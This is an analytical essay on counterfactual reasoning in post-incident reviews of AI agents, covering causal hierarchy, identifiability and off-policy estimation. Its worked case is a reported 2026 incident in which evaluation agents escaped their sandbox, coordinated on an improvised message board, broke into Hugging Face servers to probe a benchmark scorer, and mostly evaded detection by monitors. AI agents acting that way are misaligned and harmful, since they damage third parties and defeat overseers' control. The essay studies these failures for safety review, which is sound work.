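# Would a different policy have prevented it? Counterfactual claims in reviews of incidents caused by AI agents

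## What a post-incident review asks, and what a counterfactual claim is

A post-incident review investigates something that has gone wrong. Reviewers establish what happened, look for the causes, and ask what would have prevented the incident. Airlines, hospitals and factories have run such reviews for decades, and companies that build or use AI agents now run them too. An answer to the question about prevention is a counterfactual claim, which is a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different, such as "The data would have survived if the agent had asked first."

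An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on the world without step-by-step direction. Most current agents consist of a language model and scaffolding, the code that feeds text to the model and turns its output into commands for tools such as a browser or a terminal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. The paper mentions an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the system until the machine no longer worked.

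A policy is whatever determines the agent's actions given what it has seen: its model, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. This is broader than the everyday sense of the word, so withdrawing a permission changes the policy, just as replacing the model does. A trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions and results in one run of the agent. A log is the part of the trajectory that was recorded, which can be a small part. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

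In an invented example, a company uses an agent to clear unwanted files off its servers. Under policy A, the agent immediately deletes any file it judges to be unwanted. Under policy B, it first asks a person to confirm. Policy A causes harm in 10% of runs. Policy B still causes harm in 4%, because people sometimes approve deletions they should have refused. We assume that both figures are exact and apply to the same mix of jobs. One run under policy A destroyed customer data. Would policy B have prevented the loss?

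### Who asks, and why

Developers are usually the first to ask whether a different policy would have prevented an incident, because they hold the logs and have to decide what to change. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to its technical report, OpenAI investigated to reconstruct what the agents did, understand why the safeguards failed, and prevent a recurrence. The report also contains counterfactual claims, including that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

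It is harder to say whether an earlier response would have spared Hugging Face. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that the run need not stop. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI took the compromised software service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and from July 8 agents were exploiting a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same software. A reader could argue from this timeline either that stopping the run in June would have prevented the incident or that it would have delayed it by a few days.

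Outside investigators want an account that does not depend on the developer's own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face incident, done for the evaluation organisation METR with help from Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR had already urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted to know which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. With an answer, a developer would know what to change in training or deployment.

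Regulators ask for incident reviews on behalf of people who might be harmed by the next incident. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* summarises Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents and not to alter the evidence. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI went further, calling for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis". When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not yet described how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on.

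Courts ask because liability often turns on the answer. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, a paper of 1999, gives the common standard: the plaintiff wins if it is "more probable than not" that the defendant's action caused the damage, which means proving that the damage would not have occurred but for that action. (Pearl calls the relevant quantity the probability of necessity: the probability that the harm would not have occurred under the alternative, given that it did occur under the policy in force.)

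These people don't all need the same thing from the answer. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) cites research on the reports that professional pilots write after near misses. A pilot writes that the landing attempt would never have begun if the controller's words had been clear, and then resolves to repeat every instruction back. The resolution may be a good one even if the pilot is wrong about that particular landing. A plaintiff, however, has to be right about the particular case, because the claim for damages is about one loss. Much confusion about prevention comes from using evidence that a policy is good in general to decide whether it would have prevented a specific incident. The theory of causation distinguishes these two questions exactly.

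### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still presents them in much the same notation.

Seeing is about which things occur together, such as how often data loss followed in logged runs where the agent had asked for confirmation. This is written P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where x was observed. Doing is about what happens if we act, such as how often the company would lose data if it made its agent ask every time. This is written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that somebody sets x from outside rather than just observing it. Imagining is about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. This agent did not ask, and the data is gone; would the data still exist if the agent had asked? This is written P(y_x | x′, y′),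 the probability that y would have resulted from x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred.

The answers can differ widely within a single situation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary drug. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and only they develop a certain symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else, and doctors mostly give it to patients with the symptom. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks very effective. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would survive if no one did. The records are misleading because the doctors had been choosing the patients it helps. Of the patients who went untreated and died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken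 the drug.

An agent's log can be misleading in the same way. If an agent asks for confirmation mainly when a job looks dangerous, losses may be more common in the runs where it asked, which would make asking look harmful.

Assigning the drug or the policy at random solves that problem and answers the second-level question. No such experiment can answer the third-level question, because it is about patients who have already died. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) restates what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference: each case has an outcome with exposure and an outcome without it, and nobody can observe both in the same case, however many cases they study.

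### Computing what would have happened

To reason about the missing half of the pair, one needs a model that covers both halves. The usual tool is a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each event from its causes and from unobserved noise. In the simplest case there is one equation:

outcome = f(action, noise)

The function f is deterministic, so once the noise is fixed, the outcome follows. Noise here means everything else that affects the outcome but that the model does not track. For the clean-up agent, it would include which files other programs were using that day, the random draws that determine the language model's words, and how carefully the person confirming a deletion would have read the request. To be complete, the model also needs a probability for each value of the noise. Pearl calls this picture "quasi-deterministic" because chance enters only through prior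 conditions that nobody knows. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the definitions in the form that a review of an agent needs, covering whole policies and treating a single fixed action as a special case.

Given such a model, Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps. First, infer the noise from what actually happened. Then change the action, leaving everything else in the model alone. Finally, recompute the outcome with the inferred noise and the new action. (Pearl's names for the steps are abduction, action and deduction.)

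Tsirtsis and colleagues work through a case short enough to check by hand. A patient either gets a treatment (T = 1) or does not (T = 0), and either goes blind (B = 1) or does not (B = 0). One person in a hundred has a rare condition, written U = 1. The model has two lines, the first of which contains a coin flip V that decides who gets treated:

T = V

B = T × U + (1 − T) × (1 − U)

In words, treatment blinds people who have the condition, and lack of treatment blinds everybody else. Suppose a patient got the treatment and went blind. The first step is to work out U. With T = 1, the second line becomes B = U, and B is 1, so U must be 1, which means this patient has the condition. The second step is to replace the first line with T = 0. The third is to recompute B, which gives B = 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so without the treatment the patient would have kept their sight. The answer involves no probability,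 although before the treatment anyone would have put the patient's chance of having the condition at 1%.

In this example, treating everyone blinds 1% of patients, and treating no one blinds 99%. The treatment is by far the better policy, but it is also the reason this patient is blind. A policy can therefore do better than the alternative across many cases and still have caused the harm in the case under review.

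The answer in this example is certain because the equations are given and only one value of the noise fits what happened. If several values had fit, the first step would have given a probability for each, and the final answer would have been a probability too, which is often good enough. Not knowing the equations is a much more serious problem, and people reviewing an incident normally don't know them.

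### When the data leave the answer open

A quantity is identifiable if every model consistent with the available data and the stated assumptions gives the same value for it. In Pearl's formal definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same probabilities for everything observed must also give the same value for the quantity. Stronger assumptions rule out more models, so they can make a quantity identifiable without new data. Tsirtsis and colleagues stress that if a quantity is not identifiable, no amount of data of the same kind will yield an estimate of it.

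Pearl's example is a bet on a fair coin. You call heads and, without seeing the coin, learn that you have won a dollar. Whether you would also have won with tails depends on the rule of the bet. If a correct call wins, the coin must have landed heads, and tails would have lost. If the bookmaker ignores your call and pays out whenever the coin lands heads, you would have won anyway. Under either rule, an experiment that assigned calls at random would find that you win half the time whichever side you call. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same example in terms of effects. Changing the guess has no effect on average under either rule, but in an individual case it always reverses the result under the first rule and never does under the second.

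Knowing the bookmaker's rules doesn't quite settle what would have happened if the bettor had called differently. Suppose a correct call wins, the bettor called heads, and everyone saw the coin land heads. Whether a call of tails would have lost depends on whether the coin would still have landed heads. Pearl reports an objection by the statistician Philip Dawid that if the toss comes after the call, saying a different word might alter the coin's path.

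- The coin would have landed heads regardless, and a call of tails would certainly have lost.
- A different call amounts to a fresh toss, and tails would have lost with probability one half.
- A different call always turns the coin over, and tails would certainly have won.

All three are consistent with a fair coin and a fair game. We know the last is absurd from physics, not from any record of wins and losses. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) treats the actual world and the imagined one as two halves of a single probability space, with one coin flip in each. Knowing that each flip is fair doesn't determine how the two are related, so whoever builds the model has to choose explicitly. This choice is a noise model, an assumption about how the same unobserved chance factors would have acted under a different action.

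Pearl replies to Dawid by supposing that the caller and the coin are in distant rooms, and that the coin is tossed a split second after the call, before light could travel from one room to the other. It is then hard to deny that the coin would have landed the same way whatever the call. This is a good reply, and it works by adding knowledge of the mechanism, which more tosses would not have provided.

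Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the coin is a typical case. One level "collapses" into a lower one when every model that matches the true one on all lower-level facts also matches it on all higher-level facts. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that this almost never happens. If a structural causal model were drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that its levels collapse would be zero. For the step from doing to imagining, the proof slightly alters a model to change how the outcomes of different actions pair up across cases, while keeping the frequencies under each action the same. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) restates the result that two models that match at a lower level generally need not match at a higher one.

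In one of their examples, which is close to what a reviewer faces, a randomised trial finds that a treatment makes no difference to survival, and one patient who took it died. In one model that fits the trial perfectly, the patient would have died anyway. In another that fits it equally well, the patient would certainly have lived without the treatment. A trial does settle every counterfactual in exceptional cases where the action alone determines the outcome, with no noise. The clean-up agent, with its 10% and its 4%, is not such a case, but an agent whose "delete" command always destroyed the data and whose "ask" always saved it would be.

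The theorem guarantees that lower-level data leave some higher-level questions unsettled, but a particular question may still have a definite answer, or a narrow range of answers. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, and much of their field consists of finding modest assumptions that allow inferences from one level to the next. The clean-up agent's two harm rates belong to the second level, and the question about the lost customer data belongs to the third. To get from the rates to a definite answer about that loss, a reviewer has to add an assumption about how the harm comes about, and anyone who doubts the finding is entitled to know what that assumption is.

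## Stating exactly what is claimed to have been preventable

After the clean-up agent destroyed the customer's data, a reviewer might write, "A confirmation step would have prevented this." People could agree with that sentence but mean different things by it. An engineer might mean that the agent would have sent a request naming the files it was about to delete. A manager might mean that agents that ask first lose data less often. The customer's lawyer would mean that this customer's data would still exist. Any one of these claims could be true while the others were false, and each would need different evidence.

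### Component, rate and incident claims

A component claim is a claim about what one part, such as a monitor, would have output on the recorded input. Suppose the company has a monitor that reads commands before they run, and somebody had switched it off that day. The reviewer can feed it the logged command now and see whether it raises a flag. If the log holds everything the monitor would have read, and the monitor hasn't changed since, the answer is about as solid as anything in a review gets. (A monitor that is itself a language model may answer differently from one try to the next, so the reviewer should run it several times and give the proportion.)

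A rate claim is about how often harm occurs under another policy across many situations of a given kind, such as "Asking first cuts data loss from 10% of runs to 4%." It belongs to Pearl's second level, doing, and an experiment that assigns policies at random can settle it.

An incident claim is a claim that this particular harm would not have happened under another policy. It is therefore a third-level claim, which experiments alone normally cannot establish.

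Inferring any of these claims from another requires extra premises. A monitor can flag a deletion and the data can still be lost because nobody was reading the alerts. Policy B loses data less often, but it might still have lost the data in this run. An incident claim can also be true of a policy with no general merit. If a colleague happened to back up the files that evening, postponing the job until the next day would have saved the data, even though postponing jobs by a day doesn't generally protect data.

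If the monitor would not have flagged anything the agent did up to the loss, then switching it on would have changed nothing, provided that its presence would not have altered the agent's behaviour. It is therefore far easier to show by testing a component that it would not have prevented the loss than to show that it would have.

### The five parts of a claim

Before any evidence can bear on "a confirmation step would have prevented this", the reviewer has to specify five things.

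1. The alternative policy. A confirmation step could mean asking about every file or once per job, and asking the owner of the files or whoever is on shift. Policy B's 4% belongs to one such design and not to confirmation in general.
2. The moment it takes effect. If the agent had asked from the start of the job, the person might have been weary of requests by the time the important one arrived, or might have noticed early that something was wrong. If the change comes just before the fatal deletion, everything up to then is as logged.
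3. What is held fixed. The job, the files and the person on shift presumably stay the same. It would be a mistake to hold fixed something the change would itself have affected, such as how busy that person was.
4. The outcome that counts as harm. An agent that would have spared this customer's data and wiped another customer's a minute later would have prevented the loss in one sense and not in another.
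5. The situations the claim covers. For an incident claim this is the single run. For a rate claim it is a class of runs, such as clean-up jobs on shared servers, and the rate may not hold outside it.

The reviewer's sentence then becomes clumsier but specific enough to dispute, something like "If the agent had needed the on-shift engineer's approval for each deletion from the start of this job, with the same files and the same engineer, it would not have permanently deleted this customer's data in this run."

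### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is a good case to practise on because OpenAI made several kinds of claim about it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Most of the agents that joined the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to measure what the models could really do.

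The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but some got online and began leaving each other messages in a shared software service. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents had worked out within hours how to produce the "flag", the data that counts as proof of success. In their written reasoning, however, they assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. At Hugging Face, they hoped mainly to learn more about this scorer, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include such a check.

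Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and on July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

### What OpenAI claimed

On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report and a summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three of the claims in them illustrate the three kinds. The first concerns the production harness (also called scaffolding) and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. The second concerns "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky commands. The third concerns early signals that OpenAI's staff had seen. The table lists the five parts of each claim, as far as OpenAI gave them.

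| | Production harness and prompt | Auto-review | Early signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Rate | Component | Incident |
| Alternative policy | Customer-facing harness and prompt instead of a lightweight research prompt | A second model checks commands that need elevated permissions | An earlier response, of no stated kind |
| Moment | Start of a run | Just before each such command | Not stated |
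| Held fixed | ExploitGym tasks; the rest not stated | The recorded run | Not stated |
| Outcome | Agent compromises infrastructure outside its task | Dangerous action gets a flag | An earlier response |
| Situations | ExploitGym runs | Recorded runs that OpenAI tested | This incident |

None of the columns lists the break-in at Hugging Face as the outcome. A reader who wants to know whether the break-in was preventable has to work out how each of these outcomes is connected to it.

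### A hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reported that this propensity "can drop over 100x" with the production harness and system prompt. An effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance if the experiment was reasonably sized, and it is good evidence that instructions and scaffolding strongly affect this behavior.

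It is less clear what OpenAI compared with what. The technical report first gives the figure for ChatGPT's harness. A few pages later, the subsection on production guardrails gives it for the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and attributes it to "preliminary experiments". OpenAI may have tested both. The word "can" also suggests that the figure is the best of several results rather than the typical one. OpenAI gave neither the baseline rate nor the number of runs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had not disclosed the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents, so an outsider trying to repeat the comparison would lack part of the policy in force.

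As a crude illustration, a reduction of exactly a hundredfold would have left 12 of the 1,200 agents on the message board in July. Those 12 might still have been enough for an attack, since one agent started the main board and one agent found the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. But they might also never have come across each other, in which case the chance of an attack would have fallen by much more than a factor of a hundred.

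The difficulty is that the agents influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. One agent's reasoning ran: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." When agents behave like this, a rate per agent doesn't translate into a rate per evaluation, and the rate per evaluation is what bears on Hugging Face. (How to estimate rates properly is a subject of its own.)

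### Why "would have flagged" is not "would have prevented"

OpenAI offers its Codex customers auto-review, in which a second model reads each command that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and then either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI ran this system on recorded runs ("rollouts") from the incident and found that it would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout". This is a good component claim because OpenAI tested a real system on real inputs. However, OpenAI didn't explain how it chose the runs or report how many harmless commands auto-review would also have flagged. Without that number, nobody can judge whether staff could have tolerated the system.

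In the heading of that subsection, OpenAI made the broader claim that its production guardrails "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". Detecting an incident is more than flagging most of the dangerous actions in some runs, but less than preventing the incident. A hurried reader could easily take "detected" to mean "prevented".

A flag prevents harm only if it reaches a person or program that can stop the agent and does so in time, and if the agent does not then reach the same result by another route. If a monitor always flags the clean-up agent's deletion, but staff see only half of these flags in time and then stop four out of five of those deletions, the monitor prevents 40% of these losses. Auto-review in blocking mode would have blocked the early steps. It is hard to see how asking mode could have worked, because an unattended evaluation with tens of thousands of agents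 has no user to ask. In either mode, a review that catches "most" dangerous actions still lets some through. A blocked agent also tends to try something else, and the recording does not show what that would have been.

The incident offers a small test of how far detection leads to prevention. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to, but the activity continued. Staff correctly traced the June 27 alert to agents using the board, but let the run continue. Repairs after the July outage kept agents off the internet for only a few days. None of the three detections stopped the behaviour for longer than that. This is a tiny sample, but it comes from the same organisation and summer as the claims, and involves the same kind of behaviour.

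OpenAI's claim about chain-of-thought monitoring went further, because it included an alert reaching someone early enough to make a difference. In this kind of monitoring, an automated system reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had been using it on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI wrote that if its "currently deployed" system had been running, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

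But the current system is the one from August. By then OpenAI had revised its monitoring, and it had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors for its retrospective reviews better at catching the behaviours in this incident. If the deployed system also received those improvements, its success on this incident is to be expected. The fairer alternative policy is the monitor OpenAI had in early July, extended to these evaluations, and OpenAI did not say how that version would have performed.

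Staff would also have had to respond correctly to the page. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff paged on July 9 or early on July 10 would quite probably have stopped the evaluation before anyone at Hugging Face was affected. Without it, they might have understood the page but not acted on it, as happened with the June alert. So the incident claim is plausible for the monitor and the rule together, but much weaker for the monitor alone.

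OpenAI runs classifiers for its customers that detect dangerous cybersecurity tasks and keep them from the model. According to OpenAI, these would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. That is no doubt true, since the benchmark's tasks involve attacking software, but blocking those attacks would also have blocked the evaluation. Calling off the evaluation would certainly have prevented a break-in by its agents, even without a classifier. To be useful, a prevention claim should be about an alternative that still lets the work go on, or be stated openly as a claim that the work should not have been done.

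Wijk and colleagues were more reserved. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI, but they remarked in a footnote that the cyber classifiers would likely "have blocked many of the actions agents took in the attack". Blocking goes further than flagging, because a blocked action does not happen. However, they did not say that the classifiers would have stopped the attack as a whole, and they offered the remark as an impression, not a finding. Their report also does not corroborate OpenAI's figures, because they had not seen OpenAI's report before they published and checking its claims was also out of scope.

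### An earlier response

The technical report uses the phrase "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's summary post from the same day uses "should have". "Could" is hard to dispute, since staff had the signals in front of them, but "should" is a judgement about conduct, and the difference would matter to a court deciding whether OpenAI was negligent. Neither word shows whether an earlier response would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the same events as warning signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". That is a fair description of an omission, but many readers will take it to mean that acting on the signs would have prevented the breach.

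To turn this into a claim about the incident, a reviewer has to choose a signal and a response, and what the response could have prevented depends on its date. OpenAI was training new research models in May and June, including the one that later led the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up a new message board in July had been trained while an earlier board and unintended internet access were available. If OpenAI had shut both down in late May, the resulting model might have been less inclined to look for such things. Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would have changed much less about the model, and might only have delayed the break-in.

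I therefore put more weight on May than on June as the time when the break-in could still have been avoided. The claim about May is also harder to prove, because weeks of training would have gone differently and no log shows how.

### The tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI also reported that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever answered correctly before the incident. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, they came up about 47 times as often as the rest (0.93/198 against 0.07/700). This association does not show that removing the unsolved tasks would have prevented the attack.

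The alternative policy needs care, because an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. Some tasks are impossible because they contain a real flaw that cannot be turned into the kind of attack the benchmark asks for. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post about the benchmark, reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate 60–70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard set-up. That would make roughly 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks impossible, yet every impossible task should be among the 198 that nobody had solved. The estimate may be rough, or some impossible tasks may have been recorded as solved, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. If the creators are right, removing the 198 would have left at least 70 impossible tasks in the evaluation. It would also have removed any tasks that were solvable but very hard, which best measure the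 limits of a strong model.

Next, the reviewer needs to know that the tasks caused the behaviour. Decent evidence suggests that they contributed. Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. The agent that started the main message board did so after working for hours and concluding that the bug it was supposed to use could not yield the flag. In its first message, it asked for ideas.

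But agents on unsolved tasks also tend to work longer, because success never ends their run. OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board. If long runs are the real cause, removing the 198 tasks and giving the agents just as long on other hard ones might have changed little. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some agents solvable tasks with very large budgets and others impossible tasks with small ones.

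Even if the unsolved tasks drove most of the activity, the attack might have happened without them. The other 7% of the tasks discussed had each been solved by at least one model. The agents working on those may only have joined an existing board, but one of them might have started a board if nobody else had, and one would have been enough. The board that agents built in May is another reason for doubt. It grew out of training tasks unrelated to ExploitGym, in which agents lacked a file they needed, so removing tasks from an evaluation in July would not have undone whatever the model had learned by then.

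To settle the rate claim, OpenAI could run the whole evaluation many times in a sealed copy of its environment, with and without the 198 tasks, keeping the number of agents and their budgets the same, and count the runs in which any agent broke out. Each run would count as one observation, because its agents affect one another. If agents broke out in 40 of 50 runs with the tasks and in 10 of 50 without, removing the tasks would clearly be worthwhile. Whether removing them would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face would still depend on an assumption about chance. Wijk and colleagues could not have run even a small version of this experiment on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI had locked that model away after the incident.

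## Estimating from logs how often another policy causes harm

A reviewer who cannot run an experiment may still have logs of thousands of ordinary runs. Off-policy evaluation uses runs under one policy to estimate how another policy would perform. It can support claims about how often a policy causes harm, but even ideal logs cannot show whether the other policy would have saved a particular customer's data.

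The clean-up agent's two harm rates have been exact so far. Suppose instead that they come from logs of 5,000 jobs, each involving at least one deletion. Policy A handled 4,900 of the jobs and caused harm in 490. Policy B handled 100 and caused harm in 4. The proportions are still 10% and 4%, but each now has a margin of error. The 95% interval for A's rate is about 9.2% to 10.9%, and the interval for B's is about 1.1% to 9.9%. (The method behind these intervals captures the true rate in at least 95% of samples.)

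If B's true rate were 10%, 100 runs would contain four or fewer harms only about 2.4% of the time. So B is probably safer, but it might cut the loss rate by almost 90% or by hardly anything. To estimate B's rate to within one percentage point, the company would need about 1,500 runs under B, and more runs under A would not improve that estimate.

The textbook shortcut of going about two standard errors either side of the estimate is also unreliable when harms are rare. For B it gives a range of 0.2% to 7.8%, and the upper limit is too low. For a policy with no harms in 100 runs, it gives a margin of error of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 3.6%.

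These calculations treat the runs as independent, which the agents on OpenAI's message board were not.

### When logs are enough

More runs reduce sampling error, but they don't help if the wrong kind of runs were logged. The rate of harm under a new policy is normally identifiable from runs under an old one only if two conditions hold.

First, the log must contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and the harm. Any such influence missing from the log is an unobserved confounder. For example, if operators send the riskiest jobs to B without recording why, the job's risk is a confounder.

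Second, the old policy must sometimes have taken, in the same circumstances, the actions that the new one would take. This condition is called overlap, or support. Those actions can be rare in the logs, but the estimate is then less precise.

A reviewer can partly check overlap by reading the log. The first condition is harder to check because no statistical test can verify that a dataset includes all the confounders, as *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) stresses. Someone who knows how the work is done in practice has to make that judgement.

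Confounding is easier to avoid with AI agents than with doctors. A doctor's decision may depend on how a patient looks, which is rarely recorded. A language model's choice depends only on its input and some random draws, so a log of the complete input contains every common cause of that choice and the outcome. Confounding can still arise when operators choose which policy to run, when staff step in halfway, or when logs omit part of the input.

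### Weighting the logged runs

Importance sampling is the standard way to turn runs under an old policy into an estimate for a new one. It gives more weight to runs that the new policy would have produced more often. To derive the weights, let h₁ be what the agent has seen before its first action a₁, let h₂ be everything it has seen and done before its second action a₂, and so on up to the last action, a_T. The probability of a whole run under the old policy is a product in which the agent and its environment take turns:

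P_old(run) = p(h₁) × old(a₁ | h₁) × p(h₂ | h₁, a₁) × old(a₂ | h₂) × …

Here old(a₁ | h₁) is the probability that the old policy chooses a₁ after h₁. The factors written p describe the environment, including which jobs come in and how files, servers and people respond. Under the new policy, the agent's factors change but the environment's stay the same, provided that there is no unobserved confounder. When we divide one probability by the other, the environment's factors therefore cancel, leaving the weight:

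w = [new(a₁ | h₁) / old(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [new(a_T | h_T) / old(a_T | h_T)]

This is very convenient, because nobody needs to know how the environment works. Let Y be 1 if a run ends in harm and 0 if it does not. The harm rate under the new policy is the sum of P_new(run) × Y over all possible runs. Since P_new(run) = w × P_old(run), that sum is also the average of w × Y under the old policy, and the n logged runs provide an estimate of it:

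estimated harm rate = (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + w_nY_n) / n

Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before 20% of its deletions, and a new policy would ask before 90%. A run with one deletion gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 if the agent asked first and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 if it didn't.

In the 5,000 logged jobs, the choice between A and B can be treated as the first action. If the company chose B at random for 2% of jobs, each B run gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50 and each A run gets a weight of 0. With four harmful B runs, the estimated harm rate for B is 50 × 4/5,000 = 4%, the same as the simple proportion of B runs that caused harm.

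The weights matter more when the choice of policy was not random. Suppose operators used B for 80 of 1,000 jobs on shared servers but for only 20 of the 4,000 other jobs, and that all four harms under B occurred on shared servers. If the log includes the type of server, each B run on a shared server gets a weight of 1,000/80 = 12.5, and each of the other B runs gets 4,000/20 = 200. B's estimated rate of harm across all jobs is then 4 × 12.5/5,000 = 1%. But this estimate depends heavily on the 20 runs with large weights. If one of the four harms had occurred in one of those runs instead, the estimate would have been 4.75%.

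The effective sample size is a useful check. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 31, so the 100 runs under B provide about as much information as 31 equally weighted runs.

### Why support vanishes over long runs

An agent may make dozens of decisions in a run, and the run's weight contains a ratio for each one. Suppose the new policy always takes the same action in a given situation, so that a run counts only if it matches the new policy at every step. If the logged action matches with probability 0.9 at each of 20 steps, 12% of runs match throughout, or about 600 out of 5,000, which is plenty for an estimate. If the probability is 0.5 per step, only about one run in a million matches throughout.

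In the second case, 5,000 runs would contain no match more than 99% of the time, and the estimated harm rate would be zero. If one run did match and had ended in harm, its weight of about a million would produce an estimate of roughly 21,000%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true rate over endless repetitions, but this helps little when a reviewer has only one set of logs.

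*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) notes that the variance easily grows exponentially with the length of the run, and describes two standard improvements. The first counts only the decisions up to the moment of harm. If the data loss happened at step 3 of a 20-step run, the last 17 ratios are irrelevant, and with a 0.5 chance of a match at each step, an eighth of runs still match. The second divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% but introduces some bias, and one run can still carry nearly all the weight.

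Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a learned policy for treating sepsis, which chose drug and fluid doses every four hours. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatments that the policy would have chosen. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

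Short runs can have the same problem if the old policy strongly favoured some actions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) analysed 44,894 stroke patients with just two treatment decisions each. One of the six treatments went to 59% of patients and another to under 2%. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients.

Another approach, used in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026), is to weight individual situations instead of whole runs. This works well when different runs keep passing through the same situations, as in a simple game. It is less promising for a language-model agent, because the agent's situation includes the whole text of its run so far and so hardly ever recurs.

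### Modelling the environment instead

The main alternative to weighting is to fit a model of how the environment responds to actions, then simulate the new policy in it. This uses every logged run, so the estimate varies much less from sample to sample, but it has a bias of unknown size. Jiang and Li explain that reviewers generally can't tell from the data how far the model is from the truth, particularly in situations the log hardly covers.

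The bias can be large. In the sepsis study, Gottesman and colleagues scored each survival as +100 and each death as −100, with a discount for longer stays. The doctors' actual results scored about 30, and preventing every death would have raised that to about 50. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would have required much shorter stays as well as no deaths.

Doubly robust estimators combine the two methods. They start from the model's predictions and use the weighted runs to correct them. For a single decision, each run contributes

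predicted harm under the new policy + w × (actual harm − predicted harm for the action taken)

Suppose a model predicts that B would cause harm in 6% of jobs, whatever the job. In the 100 jobs randomly assigned to B, harm occurred in 4%, so the estimator subtracts two points from the model's prediction and arrives at 4%. The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its answer is right if either the model or the weights are right. Jiang and Li extended the method to longer runs by applying the same correction at every step, working backwards from the end.

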